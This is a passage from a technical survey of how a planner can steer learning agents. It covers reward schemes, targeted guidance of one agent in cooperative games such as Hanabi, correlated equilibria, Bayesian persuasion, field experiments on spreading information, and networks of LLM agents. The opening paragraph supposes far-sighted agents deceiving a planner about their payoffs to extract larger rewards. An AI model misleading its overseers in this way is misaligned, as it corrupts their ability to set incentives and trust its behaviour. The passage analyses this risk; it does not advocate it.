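Baumann and colleagues' update assumes that learners respond to current rewards without considering how the planner will react. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reward slightly above 1 is enough to make a learner cooperate, but their planner could give up to 3. An agent that considered the planner's reaction might keep defecting if it expected the reward to keep rising while it did so. It could also mislead a planner that was trying to learn its payoffs, by acting for a while as if it lost more by cooperating than it really did. It would lose something during that period but might gain more from larger rewards later.

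Agents can also try to influence each other's learning. The planner's method was inspired by one in which learners anticipate each other's updates for their own benefit. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) examines what a player needs to know to steer a no-regret learner to its own advantage. Under mild conditions, a player that knows the game can secure nearly what it would get by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner choose its best reply. In Chicken, such a player can keep defecting, and once its opponent learns to cooperate, the player gets 4 in every round while the opponent gets 1.

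A planner can protect itself against agents that hold out for a better offer by announcing a payment rule and never changing it. Under Zhang, Farina and colleagues' fixed rule for simultaneous games, an agent that acts alone loses at least the bonus in every round in which it deviates, and deviating doesn't improve the offer. The other learners also have a dominant strategy, so the agent cannot permanently teach them to play anything else. However, the planner must already know the agents' payoffs roughly to set such a rule. Otherwise, it has to learn them from the agents' behaviour, which gives far-sighted agents a reason to distort that behaviour.

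## Guiding one member of a cooperative team

Agents that all receive the same reward have no reason to exploit each other or to hold out for a better offer. They can still do badly, because there are often several good ways to work together and they must all choose the same one. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether a planner can get them to do so by giving an extra goal to just one agent, and compared this with giving it to everyone. Their argument starts from a type of diagram that shows whose choice in a game depends on whose.

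### Drawing a game as an influence diagram

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, explain these drawings with a story about two neighbours. Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she did, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he decides whether to pay for a tree doctor. Alice then sees whether the doctor came, though not how the tree is doing, and decides whether to build the patio.

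The diagram has three kinds of node, with arrows between them:

- Decision nodes are the agents' choices: poisoning the tree, calling the doctor and building the patio. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.
- Chance nodes are events that nobody chooses, such as whether the tree gets sick and whether it dies. The arrows into them show what affects their probabilities.
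- Utility nodes are payoffs, such as Alice's view and Bob's bill for the doctor. The arrows into them show what each payoff depends on.

One decision strategically relies on another if an agent can't work out its best choice at the first without knowing the rule that governs the second. Alice can't tell whether poisoning the tree is worthwhile unless she knows when Bob would call a doctor and whether she would go on to build the patio. Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, because he can see the state of the tree and how it got sick doesn't affect its chances. Alice sees whether the doctor came before she decides about the patio, but that decision still relies on Bob's rule, because what she can infer from this about the tree depends on when Bob would call a doctor.

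A relevance graph shows only the decisions, with an arrow wherever one relies on another. (Koller and Milch point the arrow at the decision being relied on, and Liu and colleagues reverse it.) The arrows in this story never form a cycle, so the decisions can be solved one at a time, first Bob's, then the patio, then the poison.

When two agents move simultaneously and each one's payoff depends on both actions, the agents rely on each other. Their graph has a cycle, and their strategies have to be solved for together. The cycle disappears if one agent's payoff doesn't depend on the other's action, but letting one agent see the other's move doesn't always remove it. In one of Koller and Milch's examples, a player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees the bet but not the card. The second player still has to know the first player's rule for betting to infer anything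 about the card from the bet.

Breaking a game up in this way can greatly reduce the computation needed to solve it. Koller and Milch tested this on a game in which landowners along a new road each decide what to build after seeing the plots immediately to the north. The relevance graph splits into pairs of owners who face each other across the road. With only four owners, the usual table of strategies would have about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Solving the pairs in turn for 34 owners took about an hour and 21 minutes.

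This method finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In a Stag Hunt, for example, mutual defection is a valid solution. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) extended the diagrams to cover outside interventions in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, and point out that cycles of best replies can leave several solutions. Because a planner can't then predict which equilibrium the agents will play, it may have to check whether a change would help in all of them.

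### Three ways to organise a team

Liu and colleagues use the diagrams to compare three arrangements for a team of learners.

In the first, self-organisation, nobody guides the agents. Each agent has only the others' behaviour as a signal of how to coordinate, so the agents rely on each other and the graph has a cycle.

In global intervention, the planner usually changes the agents' payoffs to match its signal. Liu and colleagues draw this as a graph without a cycle. If the agents respond only to the signal, the graph has no arrows, because no agent needs to know what the others will do.

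In targeted intervention, the other agents adapt to the one that receives the signal. They rely on it, but the drawing shows no reliance in the other direction, so there is again no cycle.

A graph without cycles should make it easier for agents to learn separately. In a cycle, each agent's best behaviour changes whenever the other's does. Without a cycle, an agent that relies on nobody can settle on its behaviour first, and the others can then learn to work with it. The usual alternative is centralised training, where the agents learn as a unit and act separately afterwards, which corresponds to solving a whole cycle together.

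However, a signal to one agent doesn't remove the cycle by itself. The team's reward still depends on what every agent does, and by Koller and Milch's criterion, agents who share such a reward and move simultaneously rely on each other. The guided agent stops relying on the rest only if its extra goal is strong enough to settle its behaviour whatever they do. An example from Liu and colleagues shows the difference. Two logistics companies share a warehouse, and each can organise its robots to save space or to move goods quickly:

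| | Company B: space | Company B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| Company A: space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| Company A: speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a Stag Hunt, with greed of −3 and fear of 2. If the planner's guidance adds 1 to company A's payoff for saving space, A still prefers speed when B chooses speed, by 5 to 4. A therefore still needs to know what B will do, and both equilibria remain. If the guidance adds 3, saving space is dominant for A, and B's best reply is to save space too. This removes the cycle in the relevance graph, for the same reason that one promise was enough to select the good equilibrium in the earlier Stag Hunt. Weaker guidance may still move learners towards the better equilibrium, but the relevance graph can't be used to guarantee this.

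### A secondary goal for one agent

Liu and colleagues call their method pre-strategy intervention, because it adds a step before the guided agent's own decision. It works as follows:

1. The planner picks one agent and a secondary goal, and writes the goal as a reward that a program can calculate at every step. For a robot, this could be minus its distance from a certain place.
2. An added module, which is a small neural network, takes in what the agent observes and its latest secondary reward, and turns them into a list of numbers.
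3. The agent's main network uses these numbers, along with its observations, when it evaluates its options.
4. The guided agent and its module learn from the task reward plus the secondary reward. The other agents learn from the task reward alone.

Liu and colleagues measure the success of an intervention by its causal effect:

effect = P(best total with the intervention) − P(best total without it)

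The total is the task reward plus the secondary reward, and each probability is an average over the equilibria the agents might reach. Suppose the secondary goal in the warehouse is saving space, and the companies would reach the good equilibrium half the time without guidance. Guidance that made them reach it every time would have an effect of 0.5.

The effect depends only on the probability of reaching the highest possible total, so guidance that reliably lifted a team from a terrible equilibrium to the second-best one would have an effect of zero. The learners maximise their average reward rather than calculating this probability. Liu and colleagues argue that this serves the same purpose, but the two goals can conflict. In a game with a maximum score of 25, a team that scores 25 half the time and 0 otherwise is more likely to get the best result than a team that always scores 20, but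 its average is much lower.

### What the existence proof guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that at least one intervention on an agent doesn't reduce the probability of the best total, because the planner can do nothing. They also prove that some intervention has the largest possible effect. This second result applies the extreme value theorem, which requires the set of possible interventions to be closed and bounded and the probability to be upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that the probability can jump as the intervention changes but must take the higher value at the jump.

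The largest possible effect may be zero, for example if the guided agent has no influence on the others. The proposition also doesn't give a method for finding the best intervention.

The theorem's assumption about jumps can fail even in the warehouse game. If the bonus for saving space is exactly 2, company A is indifferent when B chooses speed, so both choosing speed is still an equilibrium. Any larger bonus eliminates that equilibrium, so the probability of the good outcome can jump up immediately above 2, which upper semicontinuity rules out. A bonus of 3 always works, so a best intervention still exists in this game, but the theorem can't be used to prove it.

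A planner who knows that a good equilibrium exists also can't be sure that learners will reach it. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) discusses earlier proofs that learners who start close enough to a stable equilibrium will approach it and stay. Many games have several such equilibria, and these proofs don't establish which one learners will reach from an arbitrary starting point. The paper studies learners that take into account how they affect each other's learning. In its preliminary experiments with neural networks, doing so changed which equilibrium the learners reached when they started near the border between two regions of attraction. A small intervention on one agent is also likely to matter most near such a border.

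### Three agents and three landmarks

The first experiments used the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple simulated worlds. Three agents move around a plane and share a reward for covering three landmarks without colliding. The agents can be assigned to the landmarks in six ways. If one agent always heads for a landmark that the planner chose in advance, only two assignments remain, and the other two agents only have to go to different landmarks.

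The secondary goal makes the guided agent predictable, but it often makes the team travel further than necessary. If all the starting positions are random, the most efficient assignment sends that agent to its prescribed landmark only a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues added their method to three standard algorithms, including IQL, where each agent learns separately, and VDN, where agents train together on a team value that is the sum of individual values. With one guided agent, separate learners did about as well on the task as a team trained with VDN, and clearly better than separate learners without guidance. The gain in coordination therefore evidently outweighed any drawbacks of guidance. This result fits the prediction from the relevance graph, but we would also expect it if guidance only made one agent's behaviour more predictable, without removing the cycle.

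In a second version, the guided agent headed for the landmark farthest from its teammates. This goal is close to what the task requires, and unguided agents increasingly pursued it, which they didn't do with the fixed landmark. Guided teams clearly outperformed unguided teams whose members had separate networks, but did only about as well as unguided teams whose members shared a network. If the agents can share a network, it may therefore not be necessary to guide any of them to get a good task score.

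Liu and colleagues also made one of the three agents five times as fast as the others. Guiding a slower agent led to modestly better scores than guiding the fast one. They suggest that the two slower agents had the most trouble coordinating, so making one of them predictable helped more. As in the networks of agents discussed earlier, the most capable agent is not necessarily the best target.

### Hanabi and the "5 Save" convention

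The harder test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game described in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). Two to five players can each see everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each colour and scores a point for every card in the stacks, up to 25. Three failed plays end the game with a score of zero.

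On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or rank in a teammate's hand and uses up one of eight tokens. A discard recovers a token. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card the team needs. Players therefore rely on conventions that give a hint more meaning than its literal content.

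Different conventions lead to different equilibria, and some are very poor. In one poor equilibrium, players neither try to convey information nor pay attention to hints. A player gains nothing by sending useful hints if its partner ignores them, or by listening if its partner isn't trying to convey anything. Bard and colleagues note that such equilibria are particularly hard for separately trained agents to escape.

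Conventions also limit what players can communicate, because a hint with a special meaning can't be used for anything else. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) tested a convention that a hint always points to a card that is playable now. This convention raised the average score of a program that plans by searching ahead by up to 2 points, but a similar convention for discards didn't help.

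Liu and colleagues used a convention called "5 Save". Each colour has only one 5, so a player who discards one by accident loses the team a point. The guided agent receives a penalty of 1 if its partner holds a 5 that no hint has touched and the agent gives a hint that indicates neither 5s nor the colour of any such card. Otherwise, its secondary reward is zero.

This rule penalises only hints, so an agent that always played or discarded would avoid every penalty despite never saving a 5. The secondary reward is therefore an imperfect measure of how well an agent follows the convention.

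The penalty is also small. The training settings give the secondary reward a weight of 0.02 or 0.035, depending on the algorithm, so breaking the convention once lowers the guided agent's reward by the equivalent of a few hundredths of a point. That is enough to decide between two hints of similar value but not to make the convention dominant. With guidance this weak, a player still has to know its partner's rule for giving hints to understand one, and the partner still has to know how the player will respond, much as in Koller and Milch's card game.

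Guiding only one agent still improved play. Liu and colleagues trained teams on the two-player game for a billion steps with each of four algorithms. Two of the algorithms train agents separately, and two train them centrally. With one guided agent, separately trained teams did at least as well as centrally trained ones. The guided agent also followed the convention far more closely than unguided agents did.

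Liu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that guided teams reached the preferred equilibrium and that the others were probably stuck in inferior ones. But low adherence to "5 Save" doesn't show that an unguided team was stuck in an inferior equilibrium, because it may have found a different convention that works well. High adherence by one agent also doesn't prove that the team is in equilibrium, which would require testing whether either agent could do better by changing its strategy.

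When the researchers removed the module and kept the secondary reward, the guided agent still followed the convention, but the team did worse at the task. The reward is therefore enough to change the agent's behaviour, and the module helps the agent pursue the new goal without neglecting the old one.

They also tested "The Chop", a convention about which card to discard. The guided agent lost 2 for discarding any card other than its newest card without a hint, and 1 for discarding when all its cards had hints. Guided teams again generally beat unguided teams with separate networks, though by a smaller margin under one algorithm, and often matched teams with a shared network.

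With this convention and one of the algorithms, Liu and colleagues added random errors to the agents' beliefs about the cards:

| When the errors occurred | Size of errors | Task score of guided team | Adherence to the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 0.2 | Generally above unguided teams | Still high |
| Training only | 0.05 | Above unguided teams | Similar to unguided agents with separate networks |
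| Testing only | 0.02 | Similar to unguided teams with a shared network | No clear advantage over unguided agents with separate networks |

The agents coped with the largest errors when they had trained with such errors, but errors a tenth as large removed most of the benefit of guidance when they appeared only after training.

### One guided agent or all of them

In the global version, Liu and colleagues gave every agent the module and the secondary goal, which in two-player Hanabi meant guiding both players. Task scores were similar whether they guided one player or both. But a lone guided agent typically followed the convention more closely than the two agents did on average when both were guided. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving several agents goals that don't conflict.

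In four-player Hanabi, tested with one algorithm, guiding a single agent led to higher task scores than guiding all four or none.

The comparison of adherence leaves out the unguided partner. Suppose a lone guided agent breaks the convention twice per game and its partner breaks it ten times, while each agent breaks it four times when both are guided. Targeted intervention then has the lower average per guided agent, two violations against four, but the higher team total, twelve against eight. The team total matters for "5 Save" because an agent can protect only its partner's 5s. If only one of two players follows the convention, the 5s in that player's own hand go unprotected.

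The averages come from five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Five runs are few for judging how reliably a team reaches a particular equilibrium. A method that reaches the good equilibrium 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of reaching it in all five runs and appearing perfectly reliable.

The global version is also a weak baseline, because it applies a method designed for one agent to every agent. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an example to show how much the choice of goals can matter. Two agents each pick a position on a line, and the team does best if one is at +½ and the other at −½. One secondary goal draws an agent towards +1 and another draws it towards −1, and the planner sets how much weight each agent gives to these two goals.

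| How the planner sets the weights | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Best weights that are the same for both agents | −1.5625 |
| Separate weights that suit each agent | −1.5 (the maximum) |
| The same separate weights, swapped between the agents | −1.75 |

Both agents have guidance in all three cases, and the same holds for the three landmarks. Sending each agent to a different landmark would leave only one possible assignment, while sending all three to the same landmark would work against the task. The Hanabi results are therefore evidence against giving every agent the same extra goal. A planner that can tailor its guidance to each agent may do better by guiding them all.

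Liu and colleagues also compared their method with LIIR and LAIES, two existing methods that give every agent an extra reward. A team with one guided agent scored higher on the task, but that agent benefited from a human convention about how to play, which the other methods don't use. The researchers ran LAIES without one of its two components, because that component requires access to all the agents' actions during training.

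### Where guiding one agent may not be enough

When all agents share one reward, none can gain at the team's expense, so none has a motive for greed. The team's best outcome is always an equilibrium, since no agent can raise the shared reward above its maximum. Agents can still have a motive for fear, because a good action may be worthless unless others do their part. The experiments therefore cover only games where a targeted intervention has the best chance of working.

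The secondary goal also has to fit the task. Liu and colleagues state that when each agent maximises its own total, the team reaches the preferred equilibrium of the original task. This can fail if the secondary reward is large and favours the wrong action. If company A received an extra 4 for speed, speed would become its dominant choice, company B would follow, and both would end up with 5 instead of 9.

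They acknowledge that the planner must know the diagram, meaning who observes what and whose payoff depends on whom, and that this may be difficult to establish in realistic settings. But in their experiments, they chose the guided agent by hand, with little use of the diagram, and in most of the tests the agents were interchangeable. It therefore remains untested whether a relevance graph can identify the right agent in a team whose members have different roles.

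The teams had at most four members, and guiding just one agent may not be enough in larger groups. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a planner that changes some agents' attitudes to risk so that only the better of two equilibria survives in the long run. In one type of case, the share of agents it has to change doesn't shrink to zero as the population grows, so changing one agent among thousands would have no lasting effect.

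The other agents in these experiments also had a long time to adapt to the guided agent, because they trained alongside it from the start. Cars on a highway would have to respond to a guided vehicle they had never encountered. Bard and colleagues found that Hanabi agents trained with standard methods were unreliable with unfamiliar partners. Liu and colleagues leave guidance among unfamiliar teammates to future work.

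## Changing what agents know: public announcements, private signals and selective observation

A secondary goal changes what the guided agent wants. A planner can instead leave every agent's goals and payoffs alone and change only what the agents know when they choose. But information affects choices only through beliefs, so in theory it can't change the choice of an agent that has a dominant strategy.

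### Private recommendations in a game of Chicken

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Defect | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, with greed of 1 and fear of −2. It has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent cooperates and the other defects, for a total of 9. In the third, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and gets about 4.67, for a total of 9.33.

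If the planner tosses a coin in front of both agents and announces which of them should give way, each gets 4.5 on average. This is fairer than always favouring the same agent, but the total is still 9. No public signal of this kind can bring the total above 9.33, because both agents know the same thing after it and so must play an equilibrium of the original game. The planner can only mix equilibria with totals of 9 and 9.33.

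Private signals can do better. The planner draws one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and tells each agent only its own part:

| Outcome drawn | Advice to row agent | Advice to column agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 6, 6 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 2, 7 |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 7, 2 |

If both obey, each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, for a total of 10. Neither agent gains by disobeying:

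- An agent with the advice to defect knows that its partner has the advice to cooperate. Defecting gets it 7 and cooperating gets it 6.
- An agent with the advice to cooperate thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gets it (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and defecting gets it (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

The agents cooperate in the first outcome only because neither knows that the other is about to cooperate. If the planner announced both recommendations publicly, both agents would defect.

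Aumann calls such a scheme a correlated equilibrium. In general, let p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that the planner recommends aᵢ to agent i and a₋ᵢ to the others. Agent i obeys if, for every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where uᵢ is its payoff and the sum runs over everything the planner might have recommended to the others.

The planner can improve on equal probabilities. A formula in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) implies that it should draw mutual cooperation half of the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, which raises the total to 10.5. An agent advised to cooperate is then indifferent between following the advice and ignoring it, so the planner can't recommend mutual cooperation any more often. To reach a total of 12, the planner would have to pay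 each agent 1 to offset its greed. In the background version of Chicken, the same formula gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 and raises the total from 5 to only 5.33.

Sending a signal to just the row agent would achieve none of this, because the column agent would behave the same way whatever the signal was, and the result would again be one of the original equilibria. The planner has to give each agent different advice.

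Recommendations are useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent does better by defecting no matter what the planner recommends. They can help in the Stag Hunt, but they don't need to be private. If the planner publicly recommends mutual cooperation and each agent expects the other to obey, both will cooperate.

### Whether agents obey

A correlated equilibrium gives each agent a reason to obey the planner if the other does. Both agents could still ignore the planner, so it falls short of unique implementation. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the planner can rule this out at no cost by promising payments. In Aumann's game with equal probabilities, the planner can promise slightly more than 2 to any agent that obeys while its partner doesn't. Obeying is then the best choice whatever the partner does, and the planner owes nothing if both obey.

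In laboratory tests without such promises, people usually follow good advice. Forges and Ray describe Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with the game of Chicken, in which people followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that didn't. In another experiment, Bone and colleagues chose the payoffs so that obeying was worth 3 points whichever action the planner recommended. People still followed private advice to cooperate more often (75%) than private advice to defect (65%). Some may have been reluctant to exploit a partner or hoped for mutual cooperation.

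Agents might also agree to follow the planner's advice before they see it. *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection to the Price of Anarchy* (2020) ranks such schemes above ordinary private signals, which in turn rank above public signals and full disclosure. The agents give up the chance to disobey advice they dislike, so the planner has more schemes to choose from. Forges and Ray give an example in which no ordinary recommendations can improve on payoffs of 3 each, but agents who commit in advance can get 4 on average. Each of them gets 3, 7 or 2 with equal probability, so they risk getting less than 3. When researchers tried a similar scheme in the laboratory, fewer than 10% of pairs accepted it, although about 70% of people accepted a lottery with the same prizes when deciding alone.

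### Persuading several agents

Aumann's recommendations tell an agent only about what its partner will do. Often the planner also knows something about the world that the agents don't. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) traces the standard model of this situation to Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). In this model, the planner commits in advance to a rule for which signal to send in each state of the world. The agents know the rule and draw the correct conclusions from each signal.

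Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.3, and an agent adopts it only if it thinks the technology is at least 50% likely to be good. Without information, the agent never adopts. If the planner always reveals the truth, the agent adopts 30% of the time. But the planner can instead recommend adoption whenever the technology is good and also 3/7 of the time when it is bad. The recommendation then arrives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The technology is good in half of those cases, so the agent follows the recommendation and adopts 60% of the time. This helps a planner that wants adoption, but the agent gains nothing, because whenever it adopts, it is indifferent between adopting and not adopting.

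With two such agents, the value of private signals depends on what the planner wants:

| Planner's aim | Success with the best public signal | Success with the best private signals |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents adopt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one agent adopts | 60% | 90% |

To get at least one adopter, the planner recommends adoption to both agents if the technology is good. If it is bad, the planner recommends adoption to the first agent alone with probability 3/7, to the second alone with probability 3/7, and to neither with probability 1/7. Each agent still receives the recommendation 60% of the time, and the technology is still good in half of those cases, but the planner no longer misleads both agents when misleading one is enough. If the planner needs both to adopt, it has to mislead them together, so a public announcement works just as well.

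Private signals can also help when some agents are harder to convince than others. Suppose the second agent adopts only if the technology is at least 75% likely to be good. The best public signal then produces 0.8 adopters on average, because it has to be reliable enough to convince the more sceptical agent. With private signals, the planner can persuade the first agent 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, for an average of 1 adopter.

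*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) credits Arieli and Babichenko with identifying the exact conditions under which public signals do as well as private ones. For a planner that values an extra adopter at least as much when more of the other agents adopt, *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) shows that the advantage of private signals grows at most in proportion to the number of agents.

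That advantage disappears if the agents share their signals. In the scheme that reached 90%, if two agents learn that only one of them received a recommendation, they know that the technology is bad. If they always share, at least one adopts only 30% of the time, and the planner would have done twice as well with a public signal. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* mentions this kind of sharing as one reason to study public signals, along with the cost of reaching a large population privately. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) covers cases between private and public signals, such as a planner that informs a few agents in a network and lets the information spread along its links.

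In these examples, one agent's adoption doesn't affect the other's payoff. When it does, the planner must also consider how the agents' actions interact. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) finds that a planner acting for a group of firms should use its recommendations to move the firms' actions apart if the actions are strategic substitutes and closer together if they are complements. This can be worthwhile even if each firm's action then responds less closely to market conditions. Aumann's scheme follows the same logic, since it never recommends that both agents defect.

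### When a truthful announcement does harm

A public signal can lower welfare even if the planner is honest and wants what is best for everyone. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, consider a large population of agents who each want to choose an action close to some unknown quantity θ, but also close to what the others choose. Investors, for example, care about what a company is worth and about what other investors think it is worth. Agent i's best reply is

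aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā)

where ā is the average action, Eᵢ is what agent i expects, and r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others.

Each agent sees a public signal of θ and a private one of its own. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of each private signal. An agent that cared only about θ would put a weight of α/(α + β) on the public signal. In equilibrium, the agents give it more weight:

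α/(α + β(1 − r))

Agents rely on the public signal because everyone sees it, which makes it a better guide to what the others will do. But any error in it then moves the whole population in the wrong direction.

In this model, an agent benefits from being closer to the others than they are to each other, so one agent's gain from matching is another's loss. These gains and losses cancel out in total welfare, which depends only on how far the agents are from θ. The average squared error is

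(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

The table gives some values for r = 0.75 and private signals with a precision of 1.

| Precision of public signal | Most accurate weight on it | Actual weight on it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

An announcement makes the group more accurate if it is precise but less accurate if it is vague. Morris and Shin conclude that when people are already well informed, an official body should publish more only if it can be very precise.

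The harmful range is narrow, however. Making the public signal slightly more precise lowers welfare only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. Svensson (2005), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, therefore argued that the model supports transparency except in very special circumstances. A public signal is worse than none only if α/β is below 2r − 1. Since r is less than 1, a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none. Morris, Shin and Tong replied under the same title, calling the comment an important contribution and acknowledging that it opened a debate about how large the effect is in practice.

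The harm also depends on actions being complements and on matching others' actions having no value for the group. Morris and Shin find that if actions are substitutes, agents rely too much on their private signals because they want to act differently from the others.

Murayama (2025) shows that in networks with a well-connected core and a periphery, a peripheral agent may refuse to share a signal publicly to keep core agents from overreacting to it. This can greatly reduce welfare, because the core agents might have used the signal well.

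### Telling every household or only five

In November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500 and 1,000 rupee banknotes, 86% of the currency by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. It then changed the rules for exchanging them more than fifty times in seven weeks. In *When Less Is More*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2023) used the confusion to test how best to inform a village.

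Researchers delivered pamphlets with official rules in 225 villages in the state of Odisha, working in one hamlet per village. In some villages, every household in the hamlet got the pamphlet. In others, only five did, chosen because neighbours had named them as good at spreading information. The researchers also varied whether people knew who had the pamphlet. In some of the hamlets where every household got one, the pamphlet said so, and in some of those where only five did, every household got a notice naming the five. In the rest, households were not told who else had it.

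About three days later, the researchers asked roughly 1,080 people how many others they had talked to about the policy, and tested their knowledge of it. They also offered each person a choice between an old 500-rupee note, which a bank would accept for a few more days, and a promise of 200 rupees in cash or lentils. Someone who understood the rules would normally take the note, since the extra 300 rupees was about a day and a half's wages.

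| Who got the pamphlet | Publicised? | Conversations per person | Knowledge score | Chose the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five households | No | 0.63 | 56.6% | 5.9% |
| Five households | Yes | 1.27 | 59.7% | 10.7% |
| Every household | No | 1.34 | 59.4% | 12.7% |
| Every household | Yes | 0.49 | 57.5% | 6.6% |

Publicising the delivery of the pamphlet doubled conversation when five households received it, but cut conversation by 63% when every household did. Openly informing five households worked about as well as quietly informing every household, and better than openly informing every household. The evidence is strongest for conversation. The differences in knowledge are only about three percentage points, and the drop in knowledge when the researchers publicised that every household had received the pamphlet could be due to chance.

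Banerjee and colleagues attribute the pattern to embarrassment. Asking a question shows that you didn't understand the pamphlet if everybody knows you have it, but is normal if everybody knows that only five households do. In a later survey of 102 people in another state, 85% said they had held back from asking about the policy for fear of being judged.

Two further results support this explanation. Failing to understand a short pamphlet is more embarrassing than failing to understand a long one, and publicity reduced conversations by 1.4 per person when every household got a pamphlet with two facts, compared with about 0.3 when the pamphlet had twenty-four. Publicity also more strongly deterred people whose background suggested they knew more about the policy, and who therefore had more of a reputation to lose.

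The researchers estimate that at least a third of the extra conversations, and probably two thirds, took place entirely among people outside the five households, so those households did not simply teach everyone else. The most successful cheap policy was only partly targeted, because it gave the rules to five households but told the whole hamlet where to find the rules.

It also matters which households receive the information. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014) reports a trial in 213 villages in which researchers told three to five households about a chance to win cash and phones. About twice as many people responded when the researchers told someone whom other villagers had nominated as a good spreader of news as when they told village elders or random villagers without a nomination. A planner can find good spreaders by asking villagers, without mapping the network first.

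*Eco3S* (2026) repeated the Odisha design with simulated agents. Publicity again increased conversation when five agents had the information and reduced it when all did. The 65% reduction was very close to the real one, but the 774% increase was more than seven times the increase in the villages. The simulation got the direction of both effects right, but a planner could not have used it to predict the size of the increase.

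### Ten language-model agents that observe each other

A planner with no information to announce may still control which agents can see each other's behaviour. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this with language models that chose their actions by writing short replies to a description of the game. Contracts and mediators change such agents' payoffs or take over their choices, but the planner in this study changed only what the agents could observe.

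Ten identical agents played 20 rounds. By default, each saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round, such as the total contributed. After the first round, the planner could add links. A link from one agent to another let the first see the second's past actions but not its payoffs. Agents couldn't send messages. With 90 links, every agent could observe every other agent.

Ilami and Heydari class the first three of the six games as aligned, meaning that what attracts an individual agent is broadly good for the group, and the last three as misaligned.

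| Game | Rules for each round |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Take a known reward of 10, or pay 8 to try an option that turns out to be worth 24 |
| Sum guessing | Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the sum should match a hidden target |
| Stag Hunt | Hunting stag pays 20 if all ten agents do it and 0 otherwise; hunting hare pays 12 |
| Public goods | Contribute up to 20 tokens; each token returns 0.5 to every agent, including its owner |
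| Threshold public goods | Contribute up to 20 tokens; once the group has given 800 in total, it shares 400 in every later round |
| Crowded bar | Going pays 10 if fewer than seven go and −2 otherwise; staying at home pays 1 |

The experiment had 1,080 episodes, with 12 runs of each setting. In 504 of them, Ilami and Heydari placed 0, 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 or 90 links at random. They used another 288 to compare four network shapes and the last 288 to vary when agents could use their links. Each round counted 5% less towards welfare than the one before, and the links cost nothing.

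| Game | Welfare with no links | Welfare with 90 links | Rank correlation between links and welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Sum guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag Hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

More observation helped or made no clear difference in the aligned games and did harm in the misaligned ones. All the correlations except the one for the Stag Hunt are statistically significant. With three games of each type, a split this clean would happen by chance one time in twenty.

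Welfare in the public goods game was highest with no links. Full contribution would have produced welfare of about 12,800, and no contribution about 2,600. The observed welfare therefore implies an average contribution of about 13 tokens without links and about 6 with all 90. A token returns only half its value to its owner, so free-riding is the dominant strategy in any single round, and observing others should not matter to an agent that cares only about its own payoff. But these agents gave generously when they knew little about each other and imitated low contributions they could see.

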